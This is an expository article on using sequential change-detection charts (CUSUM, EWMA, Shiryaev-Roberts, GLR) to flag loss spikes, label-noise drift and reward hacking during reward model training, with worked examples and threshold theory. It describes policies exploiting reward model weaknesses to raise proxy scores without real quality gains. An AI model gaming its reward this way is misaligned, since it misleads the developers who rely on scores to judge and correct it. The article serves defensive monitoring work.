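# Sequential change detection for catching reward model training failures as they happen

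## What a reward model is, how its training fails, and what an alarm has to do

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect, while data are still arriving, that the process producing them has changed. It began with Walter Shewhart's charts for factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and most of its mathematics came after Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s. A reward model is a neural network that scores another model's outputs. It learns to do so from human or AI judgments about which outputs are better, and developers then train the other model to earn high scores. When the training of either model goes wrong, developers often find out only after using much of the computing budget. Change detection is a natural remedy, but nobody appears to have published a system that applies it, with calibrated false-alarm rates, to reward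 model training itself. The reasons to try it come from the mathematics and from measurements of related kinds of training run, which may not carry over in every detail.

### Preference pairs and the loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label recording which one a judge preferred. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from pairwise contests. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i > 0 and puts the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes each strength as e^r, where r is an unbounded score, and divides through by the winner's term. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, the result is

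P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l),

where σ is the logistic function. The network that computes r is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts its final internal state into one number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the pairs. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences.

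A network that cannot yet tell the answers apart gives them equal scores. Then σ(0) = 1/2 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which is roughly where a healthy run starts. If the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss on that pair is 0.127, and if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. In general, flipping the label on a pair whose scores differ by m changes its loss by exactly m, since log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^−m) = m. A wrong label therefore adds little to the loss early in training, when the scores are close together, and much more later on.

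A reward model's probabilities and loss depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither. The average score can therefore shift during a run even when nothing is wrong, which makes it a poor basis for an alarm.

### What a run logs

Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, lists what such a run records. The entries useful to a monitor are the loss, the pair accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score), the margin (the average of r_w − r_l) and the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current batch pulls on the network's weights. The tool records the gradient norm before clipping, the step that caps oversized gradients, because clipping would give a large gradient and an extreme one the same norm.

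By default, the tool uses eight pairs per step on each device and logs the average loss over every ten steps. Suppose the loss on single pairs has a standard deviation of 0.6 (an invented but plausible figure) and one step's loss jumps from 0.5 to 3.0. On that step's eight pairs, the jump is about 12 standard errors. In the ten-step average, it becomes a rise from 0.5 to 0.75, a little under 4 standard errors. Logging every step therefore makes brief events easier to catch. The default settings also filter infinite and undefined losses out of the logged average, although these are among the clearest signs of trouble in a run.

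Lambert reports that most practitioners make only one pass through the preference data, to avoid overfitting, though Hugging Face's default is three. A single pass also makes monitoring much easier, because every batch is new to the network and its loss works like a small test on unseen data. On a second pass, the network has already learned from the same pairs, so the loss can fall abruptly when the pass begins even if nothing is wrong.

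### Two phases of training

Reward models are involved in two phases of training. In the fitting phase, developers fit the reward model to preference pairs, and the data to watch are the loss and related metrics. In the policy phase, they usually freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train a second network, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

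Loss spikes and label-noise drift occur in the fitting phase. A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss above its recent level, whether brief or lasting. Label-noise drift is a change over time in the share of preference labels that are wrong. Flaws from the fitting phase may do no visible harm until the policy phase, when they lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score (the proxy reward) without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. According to Miao and colleagues, early gains in proxy reward typically match human preference, and the policy exploits the reward model's weaknesses later.

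Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether true quality has to fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as a rise in the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires true quality to fall. The looser definition is the better target for an alarm because it includes the plateau that can come before the decline. Under either definition, the proxy reward alone can't reveal hacking, because it also rises in a healthy run. To tell the two apart, developers need an audit score, which is a more trusted and more costly judgment of a sample of outputs. They keep this score out of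 training.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels connects the two phases. Developers sample outputs from the current policy, have people or a judge model compare them, refit the reward model and continue training the policy. The new pairs come from a policy that has already moved toward whatever the old reward model overrated, so the loss may settle at a different level even if nothing is wrong. It is worse if the annotators share the reward model's bias, for example toward confident-sounding prose, because the fresh labels then confirm the error, and a hack from the policy phase returns as label noise in the next fitting phase. Wang, Tian and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and argue that policy and evaluator often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

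Many current systems have no trained reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, a strong language model writes a checklist of criteria for each prompt, and a language model judge scores the policy's answers against it. The judge has no training loss that could spike during the run. But it fills the same role as a reward model in the policy phase, and a policy can exploit its biases in the same way. Experiments on rubric judges are therefore fair evidence about reward hacking, but not about the other two failures.

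### The three failures as shapes in time

Each failure appears in monitoring data as a pattern in a noisy series. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, give the conventional scale, in which a shift of up to one standard error of the plotted average is small and one of more than three is large. They add that this scale reflects how visible a shift is statistically, not how much it matters in practice. That distinction is important for reward model training.

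A loss spike is typically a brief, large jump. In the invented example above, it stood out by 12 standard errors in the step where it happened. Sometimes the loss stays higher after a spike, but the initial jump is still easy to detect.

Label-noise drift is a small, lasting shift with ordinary causes, such as a new group of annotators, revised instructions or a different judge model. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course also notes that preferences "drift during and after labeling", in which case older labels become wrong by the newer standard. If the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 15% while the network scores the truly better answer 1 point higher on average, the average loss rises by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, because each flipped label adds the score difference to the loss. A logged value averages 80 pairs and has a standard error of 0.6/√80 ≈ 0.067, so the rise is only three quarters of one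 standard error. That is too small to notice in any single logged value and shows up only across hundreds of values that are each slightly too high.

Reward hacking usually develops gradually, with the gap between proxy reward and audit score starting near zero and widening as the policy finds a weakness and exploits it more. This makes the onset hard to date. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge so that they could date it, and they still report an interval for each run, in one case from step 301 to step 443. When the onset is uncertain by more than a hundred steps, so is any detection delay measured from it.

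These shapes call for different control charts. A control chart is a rule that updates a statistic with each observation and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, charts that judge each observation by itself do best on large or isolated jumps, while charts that accumulate evidence do better on small and moderate shifts. A ramp is awkward because an alarm would be most useful while the ramp is still small, before it grows large and the damage is done.

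### The detection problem

In *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe the general problem as deciding, with every new observation, whether to let the process continue or to stop it and raise an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues give the standard formal version in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). Observations X₁, X₂, … arrive one at a time. Before an unknown change point γ, they are independent draws from a distribution f₀, and the process is in control. From γ onward, they are independent draws from another distribution, f₁. A detection procedure is a stopping time τ, meaning that the decision to stop at observation n may depend only on X₁ to Xₙ. An alarm before γ is false, while one after γ is correct but has a delay of τ − γ observations.

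Detecting a change is easier after a run has ended, because the data on both sides of the change are available. A sequential detector has only the data so far, and reducing its delay raises the risk of false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in the plot. A statistic that accumulates evidence, with its threshold at 2, raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have shortened the delay but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

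Testing at every step requires special theory because the error rate of an ordinary significance test covers only one use, on a sample of fixed size. If a fitting run logs 1,000 values and nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level applied afresh to each value will produce about 50 false alarms. Shewhart's traditional limits, three standard errors either side of the mean, lower the false-alarm probability to about 0.003 per value for independent, normally distributed data. Over 1,000 values, that still means three expected false alarms and a 95% chance of at least one. Repeatedly testing the average of all the data so far has the same problem, because a healthy series will eventually cross any fixed significance level if it is tested enough times. Averaging also makes a late change harder to detect, because it combines the change with the healthy data that came before it.

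One could make each test stricter. To hold the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 values to about 5%, each value can be allowed a 0.005% chance, which puts a one-sided limit near 3.9 standard errors. A loss spike would still cross that limit. The label-noise drift described above, at three quarters of a standard error, would cross it only about once in 1,200 values, which is longer than the run. The stricter test therefore limits false alarms but is nearly useless against small changes. An alarm needs a rule that pools evidence across observations, discards outdated evidence, and has a false-alarm rate calculated for continuous use.

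### Phase I and Phase II

Any such rule needs a description of normal behaviour, which has to be learned from data. Quality engineers call this work Phase I, and they call the live monitoring afterwards Phase II. (These are unrelated to the two phases of reward model training.) As Zwetsloot and colleagues define it, Phase I involves examining past observations, deciding what the in-control state looks like, usually fitting a model to it, and setting up the chart. Phase II involves comparing new observations with that baseline as they arrive and investigating when the chart signals. Zwetsloot and colleagues also add a Phase 0, for deciding what to measure and how often, and a Phase III, for keeping the baseline up to date, which anyone who retrains a reward model every few weeks will need to do often.

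For a reward model, the natural Phase I data come from a control run, an earlier run that has been verified as healthy. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the usual factory guideline, which is to pick a steady period and collect 20 to 25 samples of four or five observations each, and notes that most users assume the period is steady without checking. In a training run, that assumption is false for the raw loss, which starts near 0.693 and should fall. Normal behavior for the loss is a curve with noise around it, and one control run provides only one example of that curve.

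Even when a process is steady, a baseline from finite data is an estimate. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, stress that limits set in Phase I stay uncertain, so the false-alarm behaviour of a live chart can differ from its design. With 25 samples, the estimated centre line is typically off by about a fifth of the standard error of one plotted average. An upper limit meant to be 3 standard errors above the true centre may then be 2.8 or 3.2 above it, and for normal data, false alarms on that side would occur nearly twice or about half as often as intended.

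## How control charts add up evidence of a change

Phase I gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the healthy process, which a monitor can use to standardize each new value y_t as x_t = (y_t − μ)/σ. Healthy values of x_t have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a lasting change shifts the mean to a nonzero value δ. For a reward model, y_t might be the logged loss and μ the loss of a control run at the same step. The standard charts assume that successive values are independent. This is not quite true in a training run, but the usual fixes are modifications of the same charts.

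### Shewhart's chart

The oldest control chart came from telephone manufacturing. NIST's handbook page *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* traces it to a memorandum that Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories issued on May 16, 1924. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memo's text, in which Shewhart proposes an inspection report that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Shewhart published a book on the method in 1931.

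The chart uses only the current value, x_t, and keeps no running statistic of earlier values. It raises an alarm when x_t is above a limit c, or below −c if decreases matter too.

With c = 3.09 on both sides, a healthy, normally distributed series crosses a limit about once in 500 values. That 500 is the chart's average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is 2.09 standard deviations away. Each value now has a 1.8% chance of crossing it, so the alarm takes about 55 values on average. The chance is still 1.8% after fifty values from the shifted process, because the chart tests each value separately.

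Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe this as a drawback accepted in exchange for a simple algorithm. But Xie and colleagues report that, among rules with the same false-alarm rate, Shewhart's is the most likely to raise the alarm at the observation where the change occurs.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

One way to use older values is to average them with weights that shrink with age. S. W. Roberts proposed such a chart in 1959, and it now goes by the name exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It starts from z_0 = 0 and updates with

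z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}, where 0 < λ ≤ 1.

Substituting the formula into itself shows that a value from j observations ago has weight λ(1 − λ)^j. At λ = 0.25, the weights begin 0.25, 0.19, 0.14, so the latest three values have more than half of the total weight. At λ = 0.05, the latest 14 values are needed to reach half. At λ = 1, the chart uses only the latest value, which makes it a Shewhart chart. For any smaller λ, the weight of old evidence shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ with each new observation, whether or not that evidence is still relevant.

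The alarm limit depends on the variance of z_t, which settles at λ/(2 − λ) if the values are independent. The chart raises an alarm when z_t is more than L√(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero, for a chosen multiple L. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, take λ = 0.25 and L = 3, which gives a limit of 1.134 and an average run length of 500. They calculate that this chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.9 observations on average, against 54.6 for a Shewhart chart with the same average run length. For a shift of five standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 1.03 observations against 1.32.

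The best λ therefore depends on the size of the shift. For an average run length of 500, Lucas and Saccucci recommend about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation and 0.66 to 0.70 for three.

An EWMA also has inertia. If z_t happens to be near its lower limit when the mean rises, it has to rise back through zero before it can approach the upper limit. In the worst case that Lucas and Saccucci computed, with λ = 0.133, this raised the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.1 observations to 13.3. In a fitting run, a stretch of easy batches just before a failure would delay detection in this way. Lucas and Saccucci consider the worst case highly unlikely, and suggest guarding against it with an additional Shewhart limit at 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations.

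Xie and colleagues list as an advantage that the chart needs no prior knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. This holds for updating the chart, but the alarm limit still depends on the healthy mean and standard deviation. Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, point out that the limit depends less on the healthy distribution being normal, because averaging smooths out departures from normality.

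### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. The chart drops earlier evidence, however recent, when the data count against a change. Page found it heuristically, but one can also derive it from the likelihood ratio.

For a value x, the log-likelihood ratio of the post-change distribution f₁ to the in-control distribution f₀ is

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

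which is positive when x is more probable after the change than before it. For independent values, these logarithms add. The sum of ℓ from observation k to observation n measures how much better the data fit a change that began at k than no change at all.

The average of ℓ(x) is −D(f₀‖f₁) while the process is healthy and +D(f₁‖f₀) after the change, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is defined as D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The post-change average, D(f₁‖f₀), is called the information rate. It is the average evidence of a change that each observation provides, measured in nats (natural-log units).

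Now let C_n be the running total ℓ(x₁) + … + ℓ(x_n). It drifts down before the change and up after it, so its lowest point lies near the change point. The total itself would make a poor alarm statistic, since a long healthy period leaves it far below zero, and a real change would have to work off the whole deficit. Page's chart instead measures the rise from the lowest point so far:

S_n = C_n − min(C₀, C₁, …, C_n), with an alarm when S_n ≥ b.

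C_n − C_k is the evidence from observation k + 1 onward, so subtracting the minimum means choosing the start time that makes the evidence strongest. S_n therefore uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the change point.

There is no need to store the past totals. If the new total is the lowest yet, S_n is zero. Otherwise the minimum stays where it was and S_n differs from S_{n−1} by ℓ(x_n). Both cases fit in one line:

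S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), with S₀ = 0.

The chart resets to zero when the net evidence is against a change having started at any time so far, so the best explanation is that no change has happened yet. The data from before the reset are then irrelevant to any later change, and the chart discards them. The chart also can't build up inertia the way an EWMA can, because a run of low values can't take it below zero.

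For a shift in a normal mean from 0 to δ, with the standard deviation fixed at 1, the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

Dividing by δ gives the form that engineers use:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with k = δ/2 and an alarm at h = b/δ.

The allowance k lies halfway between the old mean and the new one, so a value counts as evidence of a change only if it is closer to the new mean. If the mean shifts by δ standard errors, each value provides δ²/2 nats of evidence on average. The label-noise drift worked out earlier shifts each logged value by 0.75 standard errors, so k is 0.375 and each value provides about 0.28 nats. A spike of 12 standard errors provides 72 nats in a single observation.

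The true shift will rarely equal the δ the chart was designed for. If the true shift is θ, the sum drifts by θ − k per observation. A CUSUM tuned for δ = 1 will still climb under a shift of 0.75, but at half the intended rate. Under a shift of 0.4 it has no upward drift, so it will cross the threshold only by chance.

The derivation does not require normally distributed data. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for CUSUM charts, covers counts as well as measurements, and a reward model's pair accuracy is a count. Suppose the reward model misranks 30% of pairs when healthy and the developers want to detect a rise to 35%. Each misranked pair adds log(0.35/0.30) = 0.154 to the sum, and each correctly ranked pair subtracts 0.074. On average, the sum falls by about 0.006 per pair before the change and rises by about 0.006 per pair after it, so after the change it gains roughly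 0.46 nats for every 80 pairs.

A CUSUM for increases cannot detect decreases, so detecting both requires a second sum with −x_t in place of x_t. This is worthwhile for the loss, because an unexpected fall can mean that training is repeating old pairs. The last time the sum was at zero also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, so a developer can narrow the search to the batches after that point.

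Lucas and Saccucci discuss two refinements that help when training restarts or data are erratic. The first is a head start, which begins the sum at half its threshold instead of at zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift present from the outset from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. This trade would suit a developer restarting a run after a failed repair. The second refinement handles outliers, since a single loss 12 standard errors too high would push a drift chart over its threshold. It leaves out one value beyond four standard deviations but raises an alarm if two occur in a row.

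### Shiryaev-Roberts

A CUSUM relies on the likeliest start time and ignores the rest, even when several are nearly as likely. The Shiryaev-Roberts chart adds up the evidence for all of them. Albert Shiryaev introduced it in 1961 for a continuous-time process, and Roberts, who had proposed the EWMA, gave the version for separate observations in 1966. With L_t = f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t), the likelihood ratio without the logarithm, the statistic and its update are

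R_n = Σ_{k=1…n} L_k L_{k+1} … L_n, or equivalently R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})·L_t with R₀ = 0.

The 1 in the update represents the possibility that the change began with the current observation. The chart raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold A. It has no reset. Each possible start time has its own term in R_t, and observations that count against a change multiply that term toward zero, so its effect fades gradually.

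Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, write the CUSUM in the same units, as V_t = max(1, V_{t−1})·L_t. It differs from the Shiryaev-Roberts chart only in using the maximum of 1 and the previous value instead of their sum. Each chart is optimal under a different measure of delay. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, Moustakides and colleagues found a significant difference between them only when the change was small. Label-noise drift is the reward model failure most likely to be that small.

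The sum can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms. Shiryaev's original rule assumes that the change has a fixed probability ρ of occurring at each step, and it raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a change is high enough. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the Shiryaev-Roberts chart is the limit of this rule as ρ goes to zero. The chart therefore suits a developer who has no estimate of how often failures occur.

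### Twelve losses by hand

Lucas and Saccucci illustrate their charts with a simulated series whose mean rises by about one standard deviation partway through. Twelve consecutive values from it, six before the shift and six after, can stand in for standardised batch losses. Shewhart's chart uses x_t directly. The EWMA uses λ = 0.25, and the CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts charts use δ = 1, so k = 0.5 and L_t = e^(x_t − 0.5). All the charts start afresh at the first of the twelve values.

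| t | x_t (Shewhart) | z_t (EWMA) | S_t (CUSUM) | R_t (Shiryaev-Roberts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.12 | 0 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 4.04 |
| 6 | −0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 7 (shift begins) | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 5.51 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 53.2 |
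| 10 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 66.2 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 3.6 | 122 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 5.1 | 553 |
| Alarm limit | 3.09 | 1.134 | 5 | 500 |

The CUSUM column takes only simple arithmetic. At t = 3 the sum is 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. At t = 4 it would be 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it resets to 0. It stays above zero from t = 7 on, and at t = 12 it reaches 3.6 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 5.1 and raises the alarm. In Montana State University's notes, which work through the same data from an earlier starting point, the sum crosses the limit at the same observation. The EWMA and Shiryaev-Roberts charts also cross their limits at t = 12.

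Shewhart's chart raises no alarm, since the largest value is 2.6, and it raises none in the next three values of the original series either. None of the six shifted values is remarkable alone, but their average is 1.35, which is 3.3 standard errors above zero. A developer who knew when the shift began could have run an ordinary test on those six values. The CUSUM estimates the starting time from the data. Its sum was last zero at t = 6, which dates the change to t = 7, correctly in this case.

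Without the reset, the first six values would have left the total at −4.0, and the six shifted values would have raised it only to 1.1.

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic shows how uncertain the start time still was. A change at t = 7 contributes e^5.1 ≈ 164 to the final 553, less than a third. Starts at t = 8 and t = 9 contribute 81 each, and even t = 5, when the process was healthy, contributes 67. It was therefore partly luck that the CUSUM dated the change exactly. The speed of the alarm was also partly luck, since it came at the sixth shifted value and this CUSUM takes 10.4 on average.

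### When the size of the change is unknown

A CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts chart requires a post-change distribution, and a developer seldom knows how large a failure will be. The generalized likelihood ratio chart, or GLR, estimates the size from the data. It considers every start time k and every possible size θ, and takes the combination that fits best:

G_n = max over k, max over θ, of ℓ_θ(x_k) + … + ℓ_θ(x_n),

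where ℓ_θ is the log-likelihood ratio for a change of size θ.

For a normal mean, the inner maximum has a simple formula. If the latest m values add up to T, the best-fitting shift is their average, T/m, and the evidence for it is T²/(2m), or half the square of their z-score. The chart therefore computes a z-score for the latest value, the latest two, the latest three and so on, and keeps the largest. (To detect only increases, it counts only positive sums.) In the twelve-value example, the largest z-score at t = 12 comes from the latest six values, which add up to 8.1. The estimated shift is 1.35, and the evidence is 8.1²/12 = 5.47 nats, compared with 5.1 for the CUSUM, which assumed a shift of 1. But leaving the size of the shift open also creates more chances for a false alarm in a healthy series, so the threshold has to be higher to compensate.

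The GLR also takes more computation. A CUSUM keeps one number, but in a GLR each new value can change the best-fitting size for every start time, so in general no recursion exists. The chart has to reconsider n start times at step n, or about 500,000 in total over a series of 1,000 values. Charts usually consider only start times within a window of recent observations, and a window of 100 reduces the total to about 95,000. For one loss series, either total is trivial compared with the computation in a training step. It becomes a burden if the monitor follows thousands of series, such as a gradient norm for every layer, or if the distribution has no formula for the best θ and each start time needs a numerical search.

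A window also limits which changes the chart can detect, because the evidence for a change has to reach the threshold before the earliest part of it drops out. With a threshold of 7 nats and a window of 100 values, for example, a shift of 0.75 standard deviations supplies 0.28 nats per value and needs about 25 values. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations supplies only 0.005 nats per value and would need 1,400. Xie and colleagues say more generally that windowed charts can keep their good properties if the window grows suitably as the false-alarm rate falls.

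If a few representative change sizes are enough, the monitor can again use a recursion. It can run one CUSUM for each of, say, δ = 0.5, 1 and 3, and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold, with thresholds set high enough to allow for three charts instead of one. Another option is a mixture, which averages the likelihood ratio over possible sizes with weights chosen in advance, but this also generally lacks a recursion when the sizes form a continuous range. Both approaches require the developer to specify the healthy distribution f₀, a requirement that newer methods called e-detectors relax.

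## Setting the threshold: false alarms against detection delay

The CUSUM formula does not specify its threshold h. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. Statisticians worked out this tradeoff in the 1970s and 1980s, and found that a large cut in false alarms adds little delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth delays detection by fewer than five observations.

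### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length. Most authors write it as γ and the change point as ν, although Xie and colleagues use γ for the change point. The false-alarm rate is 1/γ, so at γ = 1,000, a chart that restarts after every alarm raises on average one false alarm per 1,000 healthy observations.

Delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change happens. A natural measure is the average delay for a change at ν, given that no false alarm came first. But Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that no rule with a given γ can minimise this for every ν. For example, a chart with a low threshold for the first hundred steps and a high one afterwards could have the same γ as an ordinary chart, but it would detect early changes sooner and late changes later.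 Statisticians therefore compare rules by their worst-case delay.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the worst case twice, over the change point and over the data that came before it:

sup over ν, sup over x₁, …, x_{ν−1}, of E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{ν−1}].

Here T is the time of the alarm, E_ν is the average when the change comes at ν, and the ⁺ counts a false alarm as zero delay. The added 1 means that an alarm on the first changed observation has a delay of 1. In 1985 Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, proposed averaging over the earlier data instead. His criterion takes the worst case over the change point only:

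sup over ν of E_ν[T − ν + 1 | T ≥ ν].

Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, prefer Pollak's criterion to Lorden's, which they call overly pessimistic. For example, Lorden's criterion penalises the EWMA for the full effect of inertia, even though the data that produce the worst inertia are very unlikely. Still, the pessimism may suit reward hacking. A policy learns its exploit from the same scores that a monitor tracks, so the onset can depend on the earlier data, in which case an average over all possible earlier data could understate the delay.

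The choice between the two criteria makes no difference for a CUSUM. Moustakides and colleagues note that both equal the average delay when the change is present from the first observation. This is the chart's worst case because the sum starts at zero, and any evidence left over from before a later change would only bring it closer to the threshold.

### Why the cost is logarithmic

Suppose a CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios and raises its alarm at b nats. In healthy data, the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) averages exactly 1, because ∫ f₀(x)·[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1. The product of any number of independent ratios also averages 1. A positive quantity that averages 1 has a probability of at most e^−b of reaching e^b. By Doob's inequality, the same bound applies to the chance that a product begun at a given observation ever reaches e^b.

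Each time the sum leaves zero, it has at most an e^(−b) chance of reaching the threshold b before returning to zero. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^b such excursions on average, and each excursion lasts at least one observation. The average run length is then at least e^b, so setting b = log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

After the change, the sum gains I nats per observation on average, where I is the information rate, and it needs about b/I observations to reach the threshold. The delay grows in proportion to b, while γ grows exponentially with it. Hence

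delay ≈ log γ / I.

Lorden proved that as γ grows, the ratio of the smallest achievable worst-case delay to log γ / I approaches 1, and that the worst-case delay of the CUSUM with threshold log γ has the same limiting ratio.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10 / I ≈ 2.3/I observations to the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5 and the added delay is 4.6 observations. For the label-noise drift of 0.75 standard errors, I is 0.28 and the added delay is about 8 logged values. A spike of 12 standard errors provides 72 nats at once, so the stricter threshold adds no delay.

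Moustakides and colleagues computed the delays numerically, so the approximation log γ / I can be checked against them. For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM's delay is 10.25 observations at γ = 1,000 and 14.83 at γ = 10,000. The increase of 4.58 is almost exactly what the formula predicts, but the formula gives delays of 13.8 and 18.4, both about 3.6 too high. A constant error like this becomes negligible relative to the delay only as γ grows very large, so the formula is more reliable for the effect of changing γ than for the delay itself. The threshold log γ is also higher than necessary. At γ = 1,000 it is 6.9, when 5.07 is enough.

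### The CUSUM's optimality

Veeravalli and Banerjee note that Page designed his 1954 procedure to be easy to use and to perform well. Lorden proved its optimality seventeen years later. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces much of Lorden's early work on change points to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden's result concerns very large γ, so it left open whether some other rule might beat the CUSUM at the values people use. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), Moustakides proved that for every γ above 1, no rule with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, than the CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly γ. Ya'acov Ritov found a second proof in 1990.

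The theorem assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Training data are not independent, and a developer rarely knows both distributions. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 is optimal for that shift, but another chart may outperform it for a shift of 0.6 or 3.

The theorem also depends on the criterion. In 2013, Polunchenko and colleagues described the problem of finding the exactly optimal chart under Pollak's criterion as still unsolved. Tartakovsky and colleagues report that the Shiryaev-Roberts chart comes within a constant of the best possible delay under this criterion. A third criterion, the stationary delay, applies when the chart restarts after each false alarm and the change comes only after many of them. The Shiryaev-Roberts chart is exactly optimal under the stationary criterion. Moustakides and colleagues computed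 worst-case and stationary delays for both the CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts charts at γ = 1,000. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the worst-case delay was 243 observations for the CUSUM and 299 for Shiryaev-Roberts, and the stationary delays were 206 and 194, respectively. For a shift of one standard deviation, the two charts were within one observation of each other on both measures.

The stationary criterion suits a factory line or a network that someone monitors for years. A reward model training run ends after a few thousand steps, and its developer wants no false alarms in that time, so the worst-case criteria suit it better.

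### Siegmund's approximation

To set a threshold, a developer needs γ and the delay as functions of h. Exact values require solving an integral equation or simulating many runs, but David Siegmund published a good approximation in 1985. For a one-sided CUSUM on independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1, let Δ = δ − k, the average change in the sum per step before any resets, and let H = h + 1.166. The average number of observations before an alarm is then about

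(e^(−2ΔH) + 2ΔH − 1) / (2Δ²).

The formula gives γ when δ = 0 and the delay, including the observation that raises the alarm, when δ is the size of the shift. When the shift equals the allowance (Δ = 0), the formula becomes H². *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a university course, gives the healthy case and explains that replacing k with k − δ turns it into a delay. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) gives the full formula.

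Siegmund's method treats the sum as a continuous path that would meet the threshold exactly, but a real sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots. For standard normal steps, the average overshoot is about 0.583. The correction of 1.166 accounts for two overshoots, one at the threshold and one at zero.

Take the common design k = 0.5 and h = 5, so that H = 6.166. In healthy data Δ = −0.5, and the formula gives

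γ ≈ (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 938.

After a shift of one standard deviation Δ = 0.5, and the delay is

(e^−6.166 + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 10.3.

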